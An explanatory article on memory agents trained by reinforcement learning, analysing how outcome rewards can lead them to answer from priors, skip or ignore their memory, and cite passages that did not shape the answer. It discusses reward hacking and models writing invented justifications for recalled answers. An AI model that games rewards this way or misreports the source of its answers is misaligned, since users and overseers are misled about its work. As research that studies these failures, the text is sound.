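# Memory agents trained by reinforcement learning that answer from priors instead of their memory

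## What is a memory agent, and what does it mean to answer from priors?

A memory agent is a language-model system that writes information to a store outside its weights and reads it back later. It needs the store because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Text outside the window doesn't affect the next answer unless the model has already learned its content in training. An assistant that talks to the same person for a year soon accumulates more text than the window holds, as does a research tool that reads thousands of pages. A memory agent keeps notes on this text and puts them back into the window later.

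The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the operation of such a store into formation (picking out what is worth keeping), evolution (merging, correcting and discarding entries) and retrieval (bringing entries back for a decision). Formation and evolution write to the store, meaning they add, change or delete text. Retrieval reads from it, meaning it fetches text into the model's input.

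Many memory systems rely on written instructions for these operations. In 2025 several groups began to train the operations instead, using reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. But a correct answer doesn't show that the agent used its memory, because language models already know a great deal and guess well. A model's prior is what it can answer from its weights alone, including guesses from base rates (the most common name, the most common city). An agent that answers from its prior may have a full store of notes that has no effect on its output.

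### One question, from the first page to the answer

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and keeps a memory of 1,024 tokens of ordinary text. At each step, the model receives the question, the current memory and the next piece of the document. It then writes a new memory, which replaces the old one, and doesn't see that piece again. In a final step after the last piece, the model receives only the question and the memory.

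In one of the paper's examples, the question is which New York city the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based in. The first piece of text shown contains an entry about Ghost, a Swedish production team based in New York City. The model notes that it has found nothing about the director, but stores the entry in case it is useful later. The second piece contains nothing useful, so the memory stays the same. The third piece contains two relevant articles, one naming Adriana Trigiani as the film's director and the other placing her in Greenwich Village. The model stores both. Its notes don't change over the rest of the document, and at the final step it answers "Greenwich Village, New York City".

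The model could see the question each time it wrote to memory, so it always knew what to look for. Everyday use is often harder because the assistant has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. For example, a user might mention her new address in March and not ask a question that depends on it until June.

### Three designs

MemAgent belongs to a family of agents that keep one short memory and overwrite it at each step. Hu and colleagues would classify it as working memory, which manages information within a single task. A single model writes the memory and answers the question, and training changes how it does both.

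Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, built a second agent of this sort, for tasks in which the model searches for its own information. At each turn, their 7-billion-parameter model writes an "internal state", a passage that mixes notes with reasoning, and then either issues a search query or gives its answer. Once the model has written a new state, the program deletes the older states, queries and search results, but keeps the instructions and the original question. The latest search result stays in view for one more turn, while the model writes its next state and, possibly, its answer. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on pairs of questions joined into one, to make the tasks long enough to need notes. They also trained a version to shop on a simulated website.

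The alternative to overwriting is an external bank of separate entries that the agent edits one at a time. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. A Memory Manager compares each new fact from a conversation with related entries and chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing. An Answer Agent later receives a question and 60 entries fetched by a similarity search, picks out the ones it judges relevant, and answers. In the paper's example, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted the entry about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager made a single update covering both dogs, so the Answer Agent could say that there were two.

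Yan and colleagues trained the two models separately, keeping each fixed while the other learned. During the manager's training, the Answer Agent served only to produce answers for scoring. The manager's input never includes the question, which the system uses afterwards to test whether the edited bank supports a right answer.

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) also uses an editable bank but trains only the writer. The bank has a core summary of at most 512 tokens, a list of facts and a list of dated events. After the writer has read all the text, a fixed keyword search pulls entries from the two lists, and a frozen model answers a set of questions from them.

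The remaining design is a bank of lessons from past tasks, which Hu and colleagues call experiential memory. The agent stores what it learned from one task to do better on the next. The stored text might be a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. Some agents read the bank only once, at the start of a task, and others return to it throughout. The definition doesn't specify which part, if any, training changes. Training on outcomes alone rewards success at the new task, whether or not the lesson contributed to it.

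| System | What training changes | What earns reward | Question in view while writing? | How stored text reaches the answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | One model that writes and answers | Correct final answer | Yes | Whole memory, every time |
| MEM1 | One model that writes, searches and answers | Exact-match answers, or the shopping site's own score | Yes | Whole state, every time, plus the latest search result |
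| Memory-R1 | Writer and answerer, one at a time | Exact-match answer | No | 60 entries, fetched automatically |
| Mem-α | Writer only | Correct answers, plus terms for format, brevity and content | No | Entries from a fixed search |

### Outcome reward, and how it turns into training

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or task is correct. For MemAgent it is

$$R(\hat{y}, y) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{y} \text{ is equivalent to } y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

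where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the reference answer. The formula has no term for the memory. Memory-R1 uses the same kind of reward, with an exact string match as the test.

The papers sometimes describe their rewards in stronger terms than the formulas justify. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, write of an agent "rewarded only when it strategically retains and integrates useful information". Their reward is an exact match on the answer, so a lucky guess earns the full reward. The description would be accurate if the training questions couldn't be answered any other way, but that depends on the questions rather than the reward.

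Mem-α is a partial exception. Its reward for the write at step $t$ is

$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the score on the questions, $r_{2,t}$ is the share of memory commands that ran without error, $r_3$ is a bonus for brevity, and $r_{4,t}$ is the share of operations that another language model judged valid; $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Two of the terms that concern the writing, $r_{2,t}$ and $r_{4,t}$, check whether an operation was well formed and sensible, but neither depends on whether the answers needed the entry. The brevity term is one minus the length of the memory divided by the length of the source text, so taken alone it is highest for an empty memory. The incentive to store information therefore has to come mostly from $r_1$.

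To turn rewards into learning, three of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The agent makes several complete attempts at the same task, known as rollouts, and GRPO scores each against the others. The result is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three of four rollouts on the *Big Stone Gap* question were correct, the mean reward would be 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43.

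| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stored both articles, answered from the notes | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B | Stored only the sentence on Trigiani's home, answered from it | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| C | Stored nothing useful, recalled the answer from its weights | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D | Stored only the Ghost entry, answered "New York City" | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

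Training then makes the tokens in A, B and C more likely and the tokens in D less likely. For each token, the method multiplies the advantage by a ratio $\rho$: the probability of that token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. In the MemAgent version, the quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{low},\, 1+\varepsilon_{high})\,A\big),$$

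with a small penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The clipping stops any single update from moving the model a long way. If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the group would teach the model nothing about which attempt was better.

Yu and colleagues use a variant, DAPO, with 16 rollouts per group. They don't divide by the standard deviation, so the column of rewards minus the mean already gives the advantages. Each rollout contains many separate writes, and they compute the advantage from the final answer and apply it unchanged to every write that came before. In the table, C's useless notes are therefore reinforced as strongly as A's good ones.

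MEM1 uses an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and Yan and colleagues tried both. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and measures advantage against that estimate instead of against a group. The reward still depends only on whether the answer is correct, so using PPO does not by itself help separate A from C.

Outcome reward can still produce working memories. On questions over long strings of Wikipedia articles, the 14-billion-parameter MemAgent scored 80.5% with 7,000 tokens of text and 75.8% with 896,000. The model it started from, reading the same text directly, fell from 75.0% to 2.3%. Knowledge in the weights can hardly explain a gap that large, since both systems began with the same weights, although a model given too much text may score worse than one given none. Yu and colleagues had also tried to filter out questions that their models could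 answer without the articles. These average scores don't show how the model arrived at any particular answer.

### Three routes round the memory

Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that she lives in London, and in June that she has moved to Leeds. In September she asks it to find a dentist near her home, and it searches in London. Its notes may have been out of date, which is a fault in the memory. Or it may have guessed London because more people live there than in any other British city, which is answering from priors. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which error occurred. If she had moved from Leeds to London instead, the same guess would have been correct, and an outcome reward would have reinforced it.

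An agent answers from priors when its answer comes from its weights instead of its memory. These priors include facts, such as where a published novelist lives, and base rates. An agent can guess from a base rate without knowing anything about the individual user. If 30% of the users in a training set lived in London, always answering "London" would earn reward on 30% of questions about where a user lives.

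An agent can also answer without its memory by using a cue, which is information outside the memory that gives the answer away. The wording of the question often supplies one. Yan and colleagues describe a test question about whether a man named John lives close to a beach or the mountains. The untrained model answered "mountains". The trained model selected two memory entries, one about taking photographs at the beach as a child and one about a family picture there, and correctly answered "beach". They attribute the gain to filtering out irrelevant notes, and they may well be right. But both options appear in the question, so a random guess between them would be right half the time, and neither entry records where John lives. One correct answer of this kind is weak evidence that the agent relied on its memory.

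The remaining route to an answer is source text still in the model's context, which is also a very strong cue. MemAgent removes this route at the final step, where the input contains only the question and the memory. MEM1 removes it only partly. If the last search returns the fact that the question asks for, the model can copy it from the page into the answer, regardless of how good its notes are. Anything it found several turns earlier has to come through the notes.

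### Skipping, ignoring and never writing

The routes describe where an answer comes from. It also helps to ask whether the memory was never fetched, fetched but not used, or never written, since the remedies differ. In the Leeds case, the bank might hold the entry "moved to Leeds in June" while the assistant never fetches it. This is a skipped read, which is easy to spot because the log of commands contains no fetch. Or the assistant might fetch the entry into its input and still search in London. The log then looks normal, and the only way to detect the problem is to check whether the answer would change if the entry did. Or nobody recorded the move in June, so the assistant can only guess in September, however carefully it reads the bank.

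An agent's notes may be missing for reasons other than the agent having learned to do without them. Yu and colleagues report a model that gave a wrong answer when asked where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. Partway through the document, the model read that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai. Its memory was already full of irrelevant notes, so when it added this fact at the end, the length limit cut the fact off. Much later it read that Warrier had worked for Tata, but the note about Mumbai was gone, and it reasoned from irrelevant notes to the wrong answer. The model had too little room and managed its notes poorly. Yet a model that already knew where Tata has its headquarters would have earned the full reward with the same defective memory.

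The design of an agent determines which of these failures training can produce. An agent can skip a read only if it decides when to fetch. MemAgent and MEM1 put the whole memory into every input, and Memory-R1 fetches its 60 entries automatically, so all three can learn to ignore stored text but cannot skip reads. In Mem-α the answering model is frozen, so training cannot teach it to disregard the memory. However, its prior knowledge still counts towards the writer's score. If the answering model can name the right city from an empty memory bank, the writer loses nothing on that question by leaving the city out.

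## Why would a reward for correct answers teach an agent to skip its memory?

An outcome reward lets the agent skip reading its memory but gives it no reason to do so. The agent has a reason when reading has a downside and does little to improve its answers.

### When a read pays for itself

Let $p_0$ be the agent's accuracy on a question without the memory, $p_1$ its accuracy with the memory, and $c$ the cost of a read in the same units as the reward. Skipping earns $p_0$ on average and reading earns $p_1 - c$, so reading pays only if

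$$p_1 - p_0 > c.$$

Suppose a large model can correctly say where a famous novelist lives 90% of the time, and its notes would raise that to 95%. Skipping the notes is then the better choice if the penalty for using them is above 0.05. For the user looking for a dentist, if 30% of users live in London, guessing "London" gives $p_0 = 0.3$. Reliable notes bring $p_1$ close to 1, so guessing is better only if the penalty is above about 0.7. Knowledge of the world is therefore a much stronger reason to skip than a base rate, unless one answer is very common.

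In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the left-hand side the realised value of a memory, which is the agent's expected loss with an empty memory minus its expected loss with its actual memory. They note that this value can be negative, because a reader may use good notes badly. It also varies between tasks. A short written ledger raised the scores of two off-the-shelf models by 0.12 and 0.19 on a multiple-choice test about users' preferences, and by 0.31 and 0.35 on questions about long chat histories.

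The cost can take several forms. A designer may subtract a penalty from the reward for each fetch. Without a penalty, a read still uses up tokens, and a rollout that exhausts its token budget before answering earns nothing. A read can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model knew the correct value of an identifier, a web search returned a different value, and the system computed its result from the wrong one. Reinforcement learning played no part in that case, but an outdated entry in a memory bank could do the same harm to a trained agent. (If $p_1$ is the accuracy that someone measured with the memory switched on, it already includes such errors, and $c$ shouldn't count them again.)

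Using a memory usually costs very little money. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested off-the-shelf models on tasks that depended on earlier facts, such as issuing a refund that a customer had agreed to in a previous session. It divided the extra cost of having a memory by the extra success it brought, to find how much a task must be worth for the memory to pay for itself. This was a fraction of a cent for every memory design tested. Agents without a memory never succeeded on these tasks, but they succeeded 83% to 100% of the time on tasks that didn't depend on earlier facts, where reading a memory could therefore improve success very little.

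### The same condition during training

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derived a version of this condition for an agent in training. (The title refers to reasoning before a tool call and has nothing to do with priors in the sense used here.) They take a single question and split the rollouts into those that call a tool and those that don't. Let $I$ be the share that call the tool, $C$ the accuracy of those rollouts, and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. In an idealised model of training on outcome reward alone, the share changes at the rate

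$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

If the tool is a memory, reading becomes more common only while rollouts that read succeed more often than rollouts that don't. The speed of this change scales with $I(1-I)$, where $I$ is the fraction of rollouts that read. This factor is 0.25 when half the rollouts read and less than 0.05 when one in twenty does, so an agent that has nearly stopped reading relearns it slowly even if reading would now help.

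In the same model, there is a limit to how far reading can fall. Training removes wrong rollouts of both kinds, so $C$ and $D$ both climb towards 1 and the gap between them closes. In the solution, the final share of rollouts that read equals the share that read among the correct rollouts at the start. If half the rollouts read at first, and 40% of those are correct against 60% of the others, reading ends at 40%. Adding a penalty for each read removes this floor, because correct rollouts that read then always get a lower reward than correct rollouts that didn't, and their share falls towards zero.

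Hu, Lee and colleagues tested the idea on image tools, not on memory. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and gave it one tool for zooming in and another for running code. They made three versions by showing it demonstrations with one tool call, two or three, or at least four. They then gave all three the same GRPO training, which rewarded only correct answers.

| Demonstrations | Effect of tool access on accuracy before GRPO | Questions with a tool call, before GRPO | Questions with a tool call, after GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
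|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Two or three calls | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| Four or more calls | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

Tool use fell steeply in the two versions that had done much worse with tools than without, which is the direction the equation predicts. In the one-call version, where access to tools had made almost no difference, tool use rose slightly. Final accuracy barely reflected these changes. The results fit the equation only loosely, because the effect of tool access is averaged over all questions, including those where the model called no tools, so it doesn't measure $C - D$ directly. These models could also see the image throughout, whereas a memory agent asked about a page it saw an hour ago may have no comparable alternative to using its memory.

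### One habit for many questions

The equation treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for every question, so it will handle questions that look alike in the same way. Suppose, then, that an agent can't tell which questions need its memory. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

Suppose that in training the agent can answer 80% of the questions from its priors, and reading its memory adds 0.5 to its accuracy on the other 20%. Averaged over all questions, reading adds $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ to accuracy. If each read carries a penalty of 0.12, the agent earns the most reward by never reading. If its priors cover only 10% of the questions in use, reading would add $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ to accuracy, but an agent that has learned never to read would miss this gain.

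| Policy | Reward in training, relative to never reading | Reward in use, relative to never reading |
|---|---|---|
| Never read | 0 | 0 |
| Always read | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 | 0.45 − 0.12 = +0.33 |
| Read only when needed | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.12) = +0.076 | 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.12) = +0.342 |

Always reading memory and never reading it get the same average reward when priors cover 76% of the training questions. So a training set at 70% would favour always reading and one at 80% would favour never reading, though the two sets might look much the same to the people who built them.

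Reading memory only when needed works better than always reading it or never reading it, so training should favour it if the agent can learn to tell from the question when that is. This is easy when one question is about the capital of France and another is about the user's landlord, since only the second needs notes on the user. It is harder when two questions ask where a film director lives, because they look the same even though the model may know one director well and have only a plausible guess about the other.

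Search agents provide some evidence on how well models separate such cases. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a Wikipedia search engine. Search-R1 used GRPO with no penalty for searching, while OTC-PO added a reward term that penalises redundant searches. On questions that typically need one look-up, the penalty cut searches from 1.41 to 1.02 per question and left accuracy at about 55%. On questions that chain several facts together, it cut searches from 3.16 to 2.06, and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. The penalised agent dropped some searches it needed as well as redundant ones. It never stopped searching altogether, so the all-or-nothing habit in the constructed example is an extreme case.

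The same trade-off applies to writing to memory. Mem-α's brevity bonus falls as the memory grows, so each stored entry lowers the writer's reward by the weight $\beta$ times the entry's length as a fraction of the source text. Storing an entry increases the reward overall only if it raises the score on the questions by more than that.

### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group, one whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and easy questions produce many of them. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is uniform with probability

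$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At 95% accuracy and eight rollouts, 66% of groups are uniform, meaning all right or all wrong, so only about a third contain both right and wrong answers. If 95% is an average over questions of unequal difficulty, the uniform share is higher. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform.

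Larger groups help, as does sampling until a group contains both successes and failures, but both take more computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that getting at least one of each takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ samples on average, where $p$ is the agent's accuracy. That is 3 samples at 50% accuracy and about 20 at 95%. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) state in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that, for memory agents, exact-match rewards often give every rollout in a small group the same score, but they didn't measure how often this happened in their own training.

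Uniform groups slow learning about memory but don't clearly favour skipping it. Questions that an agent can answer from its priors produce all-correct groups, which drop out, so more of the remaining signal comes from questions on which reading might matter. Failures in the remaining groups also count heavily. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows that as accuracy rises, the advantages of correct rollouts shrink towards zero while the few failures receive large negative ones. With seven right answers and one wrong, the advantage is +0.38 for each correct rollout and −2.65 for the wrong one. If the wrong answer came from the only rollout that skipped the memory, training strongly discourages skipping.

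On hard questions the imbalance is reversed. A single correct answer among eight receives an advantage of +2.65, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this happens even when the model was right by chance. A lucky guess about where a user lives can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer the agent took from its notes on a question that most rollouts got right.

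The balance changes once the reward includes a penalty for reading. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, but one read the memory and received a penalty of $c$, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and $1-c$. Their standard deviation is proportional to $c$, so dividing by it cancels the size of the penalty. The rollout that read gets an advantage of −1.73 whether $c$ is 0.1 or 0.01, the same as the wrong answer in the *Big Stone Gap* example. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens this effect only for very small penalties.) Without the penalty, the four rewards would be equal and the agent would learn nothing about reading from this group, but with it the agent learns to avoid reading.

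Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can reverse the result of the simple inequality. In the constructed training set, reading raises the reward by 0.1 on average. Suppose reading carries a penalty of only 0.01, half the rollouts read, and accuracy on the questions that need the memory is 25% without it and 75% with it. In large groups, a rollout that reads has an advantage of −1 on the 80% of questions that priors cover and about +0.5 on the others, which averages to −0.7. Training would discourage reading even though reading raises the expected reward. Without the division, as in Yu and colleagues' training of MemAgent, the average is slightly positive. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a designer who adds a small token penalty to break ties may get far more skipping than the size of the penalty implies.

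A large penalty for reading has a more obvious effect. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains small models to query an outside source when their own reasoning falls short, warns that a very large penalty can start to suppress successful rollouts that used the source. Suppose two rollouts succeed without reading and score 1, one succeeds after a read but loses 0.4 to the penalty, and one fails and scores 0. The successful read scores 0.6, which is below the mean of 0.65, so training makes that read less likely.

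### When the reader and the writer learn together

All of this assumes the notes are worth reading. In a system such as MemAgent, the same training has to produce both useful notes and a model that uses them. Lin and colleagues give a small example of how the two depend on each other. The correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the table shows the error rate for each combination of memory and reader.

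| | Reader that always answers 0 | Reader that uses its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Memory holds the answer | 1/2 | 0 |

When the memory is empty and the reader ignores it, the error falls only if the answer is put into the memory and the reader is also replaced. Lin and colleagues use the table to show that an improvement can't always be divided between memory and reader. They train nothing in it, but one can infer that under an outcome reward, neither storing the answer nor reading the memory increases the reward unless the other also happens.

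How serious this is depends on whether reading and writing carry a penalty. Suppose the writer stores the answer with probability $w$ and the reader uses the memory with probability $u$, independently. Accuracy is then $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}uw$. Without penalties, both behaviors grow from a small starting rate, though slowly at first. With $u$ and $w$ at 10%, only one rollout in a hundred does both, and a group of 16 contains such a rollout about 15% of the time. If each read lowers the reward by $c$ and each write lowers it by $k$, reading grows only while $w > 2c$ and writing only while $u > 2k$. With both penalties at 0.05, an agent that starts below 10% on each will give up both.

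*SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory built as a graph, contains a theorem that training the writer and the reader in alternation improves their joint performance in any round where the gains exceed the errors. In the trap the gains are zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The most suggestive measurement comes from *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026), in which a writer keeps up to 256 tokens of notes while it works through a scientific paper, and a reader uses the notes and the current passage to extract the entities the paper discusses. When the writer and reader were trained together, the reader scored 44.9 out of 100 with the notes and 44.7 without them. A frozen reader of the same size, paired with a separately trained writer, scored nearly as high with the notes, at 44.5, but only 34.3 without them.

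Joint training may have raised $p_0$. A reader that is better at extracting entities from the current passage benefits less from notes, so the writer gains less reward by improving them. But this isn't a clean test of outcome reward, because Tang and colleagues rewarded each rewrite for how much it improved extraction, and the reader could always see the current passage. On the harder task of finding relations between entities, the notes still added 2.6 points after joint training, compared with 7.6 with the frozen reader.

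Fei and colleagues argue in general terms that improving the answering model can raise accuracy while the memory bank stays incomplete. They therefore froze the answering model, but did not compare this with joint training.

There is also evidence that agents can avoid learning to skip their memory. *MemLife* (2026) compares training the writer, the reader, both or neither in a system that answers questions about long first-person video. Adding writer training to an already trained reader still improved accuracy on questions from the training domain. The reader's reward averaged accuracy with recall of the relevant evidence, so the reader got some reward for retrieving the right material even when its answer was wrong. MemAgent learned to write useful notes from outcome reward alone. It probably started with little risk of learning to skip its memory, since its base model could already take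 passable notes and the program automatically put them into every input.

The starting point seems to matter for tools as well. Hu, Lee and colleagues took their demonstrations with four or more tool calls and kept only those with the most reasoning before each call. After the same GRPO training, access to the tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas it had lowered accuracy by 2.7 points in the version trained on all the demonstrations with four or more calls.

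### Justified skipping and learned shortcuts

Many agents trained with a plain outcome reward come to use tools more. Chen and colleagues took questions that a search agent had answered correctly with zero, one or two searches early in GRPO training. On the same questions 220 steps later, the agent searched substantially more in all three groups. Some of the extra searches were redundant, and some returned misleading text that turned a right answer into a wrong one. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised tool use on an arithmetic puzzle from below one call per rollout to about one, while accuracy improved. When reads have almost no downside and the questions need them, the inequality favours reading, and a habit of reading can spread to questions that don't need it.

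Skipping can also be the right decision. An agent that names the capital of France without searching its notes on the user saves time without losing accuracy. Skipping is justified if reading the memory wouldn't improve accuracy enough to be worth doing on the kind of question the agent will get in use. It is a learned shortcut if it earned reward only because of the questions in the training set. The two can look identical in the training logs, so telling them apart requires testing the agent on different questions or giving it a memory that contradicts the model's guess.

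Chen and colleagues built a test for when skipping search is justified into their training method. For each question, the model makes some attempts with the search engine and some without. If at least one attempt without it succeeds, the method treats the question as within the model's knowledge and trains the model to answer without searching. On public facts, the resulting agent searched less than Search-R1 and was slightly more accurate. The test would work poorly for personal memories. If asked whether John lives near the beach or the mountains, a model that knows nothing about him will be right at least once in four random guesses 94% of the time. The method would then train it to guess. A version for memory agents would have to require a success rate well above chance.

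An experiment could test this theory by training two copies of an agent with the same small penalty for reading memory, one on questions that its priors mostly cover and one on questions that they don't. If the theory is right, the first copy should read less and less while its training accuracy stays high, then do badly on the second copy's questions. Removing either the penalty or GRPO's division by the standard deviation should shrink the difference between the copies. Agents whose memory is always in the input incur no penalty for fetching it, so training should neither encourage nor discourage them from using their notes on questions that priors cover.

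This argument doesn't give the quantities that determine whether an agent learns to skip its memory in practice, such as how accurately agents answer real memory benchmarks without their memory, how much training discourages reads when the reward includes no explicit penalty for them, and how well a trained agent can recognise the questions it can't answer alone. It also leaves open whether designers can get agents to skip their memory less often by rewarding individual reads.

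## Do trained agents stop reading, or ignore what they read?

Command logs show how often an agent reads its memory, but the count is hard to interpret. An agent may read less because it has learned to keep what it needs in context, or it may keep fetching entries that don't affect its answers. The few studies that tracked reading in agents trained by reinforcement learning disagree. Reads became less frequent in one and more frequent in another. In the case that looks most like a learned shortcut, the agent already had much of the habit before reinforcement learning began.

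### A model that cited one passage

That case comes from an unreviewed student report for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University. The model's memory was a fixed collection of medical textbook passages that it hadn't written, so the case is evidence only about how a model reads its memory.

The students took a 7-billion-parameter model and questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with four possible answers. For each question, a similarity search found the five closest passages. The model had to list the passages it used, explain its reasoning and pick an answer. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied 7,250 worked examples for supervised training, in which the smaller model learned to imitate them. GRPO came next, with the reward

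$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta n,$$

where $n$ is the number of passages the model listed and $\beta$ is the charge for each one. The students tried charges of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1.

After GRPO with a penalty, the model listed exactly one passage in 96.6% of its answers. About three times in four, it picked the search's top-ranked passage. The number of passages it listed had almost no correlation with their relevance. Every trained version scored below the 58.9% that the original model achieved without any passages.

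One question was about the normal pressures in the right ventricle of a patient whose doctors had placed a catheter to measure them. The model cited a passage about a burn patient with the same type of catheter, noted that the passage didn't give the pressures, and chose the wrong option. The students call this decorative citation.

They attribute the pattern to reward hacking, meaning the model found a way to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their figures only weakly support this explanation.

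| Version of the model | Accuracy | Passages listed per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no passages | 58.9% | 0 |
| Original, all five passages supplied | 57.9% | 5 (fixed) |
| After supervised training | 51.5% | 1.0 |
| After GRPO, charge of 0.02 | 51.8% | 1.0 |
| After GRPO, charge of 0.05 | 52.1% | 1.0 |
| After GRPO, charge of 0.10 | 52.2% | 1.0 |
| After two rounds of extra worked examples, no GRPO | 53.2% | 3.7 |

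Before GRPO, supervised training had already reduced the model to listing one passage per answer, and the correlation with relevance was near zero. Supervised training also accounts for the loss of accuracy, which GRPO barely changed. When the students gave the model more worked examples on the questions it had got wrong, it listed 3.7 passages per answer, which suggests that it was mostly copying its examples. The breakdown by position covers only the three versions trained with a penalty, so the preference for the first passage may also have existed before GRPO.

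GRPO without a penalty didn't change how many passages the model listed. On a shorter prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer, the model listed 1.2 passages on average both before and after training. It therefore listed about one passage at every penalty level, including zero. The penalty also doesn't explain why the model stopped at one, because listing none would have received a slightly higher reward. Only 1.3% of answers listed none at the lowest penalty, and 0.6% at the highest.

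One result fits the theory better. On the shorter prompt, every non-zero penalty pushed the average number of passages close to zero. But accuracy on that prompt also fell to between 48% and 51%. The original model had scored 59.9% without any passages, so doing without them can't explain the drop. The students mention that the penalties caused formatting failures, which might account for both changes.

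It's also unclear how well any of these numbers measure reading. The program put all five passages into the model's input, so the penalty applied to the passages the model listed. It could have used all five and listed one. Choosing the first passage isn't obviously a mistake, since the search ranked it most similar to the question. Shuffling the passages would show whether the model was choosing by position or content. When nearly every answer lists one passage, the number listed hardly varies, so its correlation with relevance would be close to zero however well the model chose.

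The passages may not have been worth using. Supplying all five changed the original model's accuracy by one point, which is within the margin of error. In the catheter example, all five were exam questions about other patients, with no answers attached. In the earlier inequality, $p_1 - p_0$ was about zero, so a model could have ignored the passages without losing accuracy. The project illustrates well that a model can cite passages that contributed nothing to its answer, but it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning caused this.

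### Recall against text in view

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) is a stronger study of how models choose between what they learned in training and what is in their context, though it involves no memory store. It examines whether reasoning models' answers come from the reasoning they write out or from recall. The paper uses "retrieval" to mean recall from the model's weights, which is nearly the opposite of fetching text from a store.

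The researchers started with multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly, and interfered in two ways. To test the influence of the written reasoning, they added a misleading line to it, such as a remark that a reliable expert favours option B, and let the model finish. To test recall, they trained the model further on a wrong answer to that question, then checked whether it gave that answer regardless of its reasoning. They also combined the two methods on the same question, sometimes steering the model towards the same wrong answer and sometimes towards different ones.

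Both methods changed some answers for every model and subject. They were more effective when they pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the models' answers split between the two. Larger models were more resistant to both methods, and all models were harder to mislead on mathematics and logic than on other subjects.

Models that learned to reason through distillation, which is training on another model's written answers, gave the planted answer more often than models that learned through reinforcement learning. The distilled models were also more likely to write out reasoning that led to it, as if they had derived it. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces models that depend more on reasoning and less on recall.

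That is the opposite of what we would expect if reinforcement learning generally taught models to answer from their priors. But the comparison is between different model families, not between one model before and after training. The distilled models were also easier to mislead through their written reasoning, so they may be easier to sway in general. The comparison also didn't test whether models rely on a stored record of something they couldn't have learned in training.

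In the same paper, Wang, Li and colleagues warn that recall can still be a shortcut during reinforcement learning. A model that already remembers an answer earns the reward however bad its reasoning is. Their proposed remedy, FARL, makes the model forget memorised answers as part of the training, so that it has to work them out. They report improvements over the base model of up to 22.8% in accuracy on the kind of task used in training and up to 5.8% on other tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning would presumably have produced some of that improvement, so these figures don't show how much the shortcut had reduced accuracy.

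For memory agents, the invented justifications may matter more than the comparison of training methods. If a model can recall an answer and then write an argument for it, it can presumably also recall an answer and then cite its notes in support. An agent quoting a memory entry before answering is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from that entry.

### Reads that fell during training

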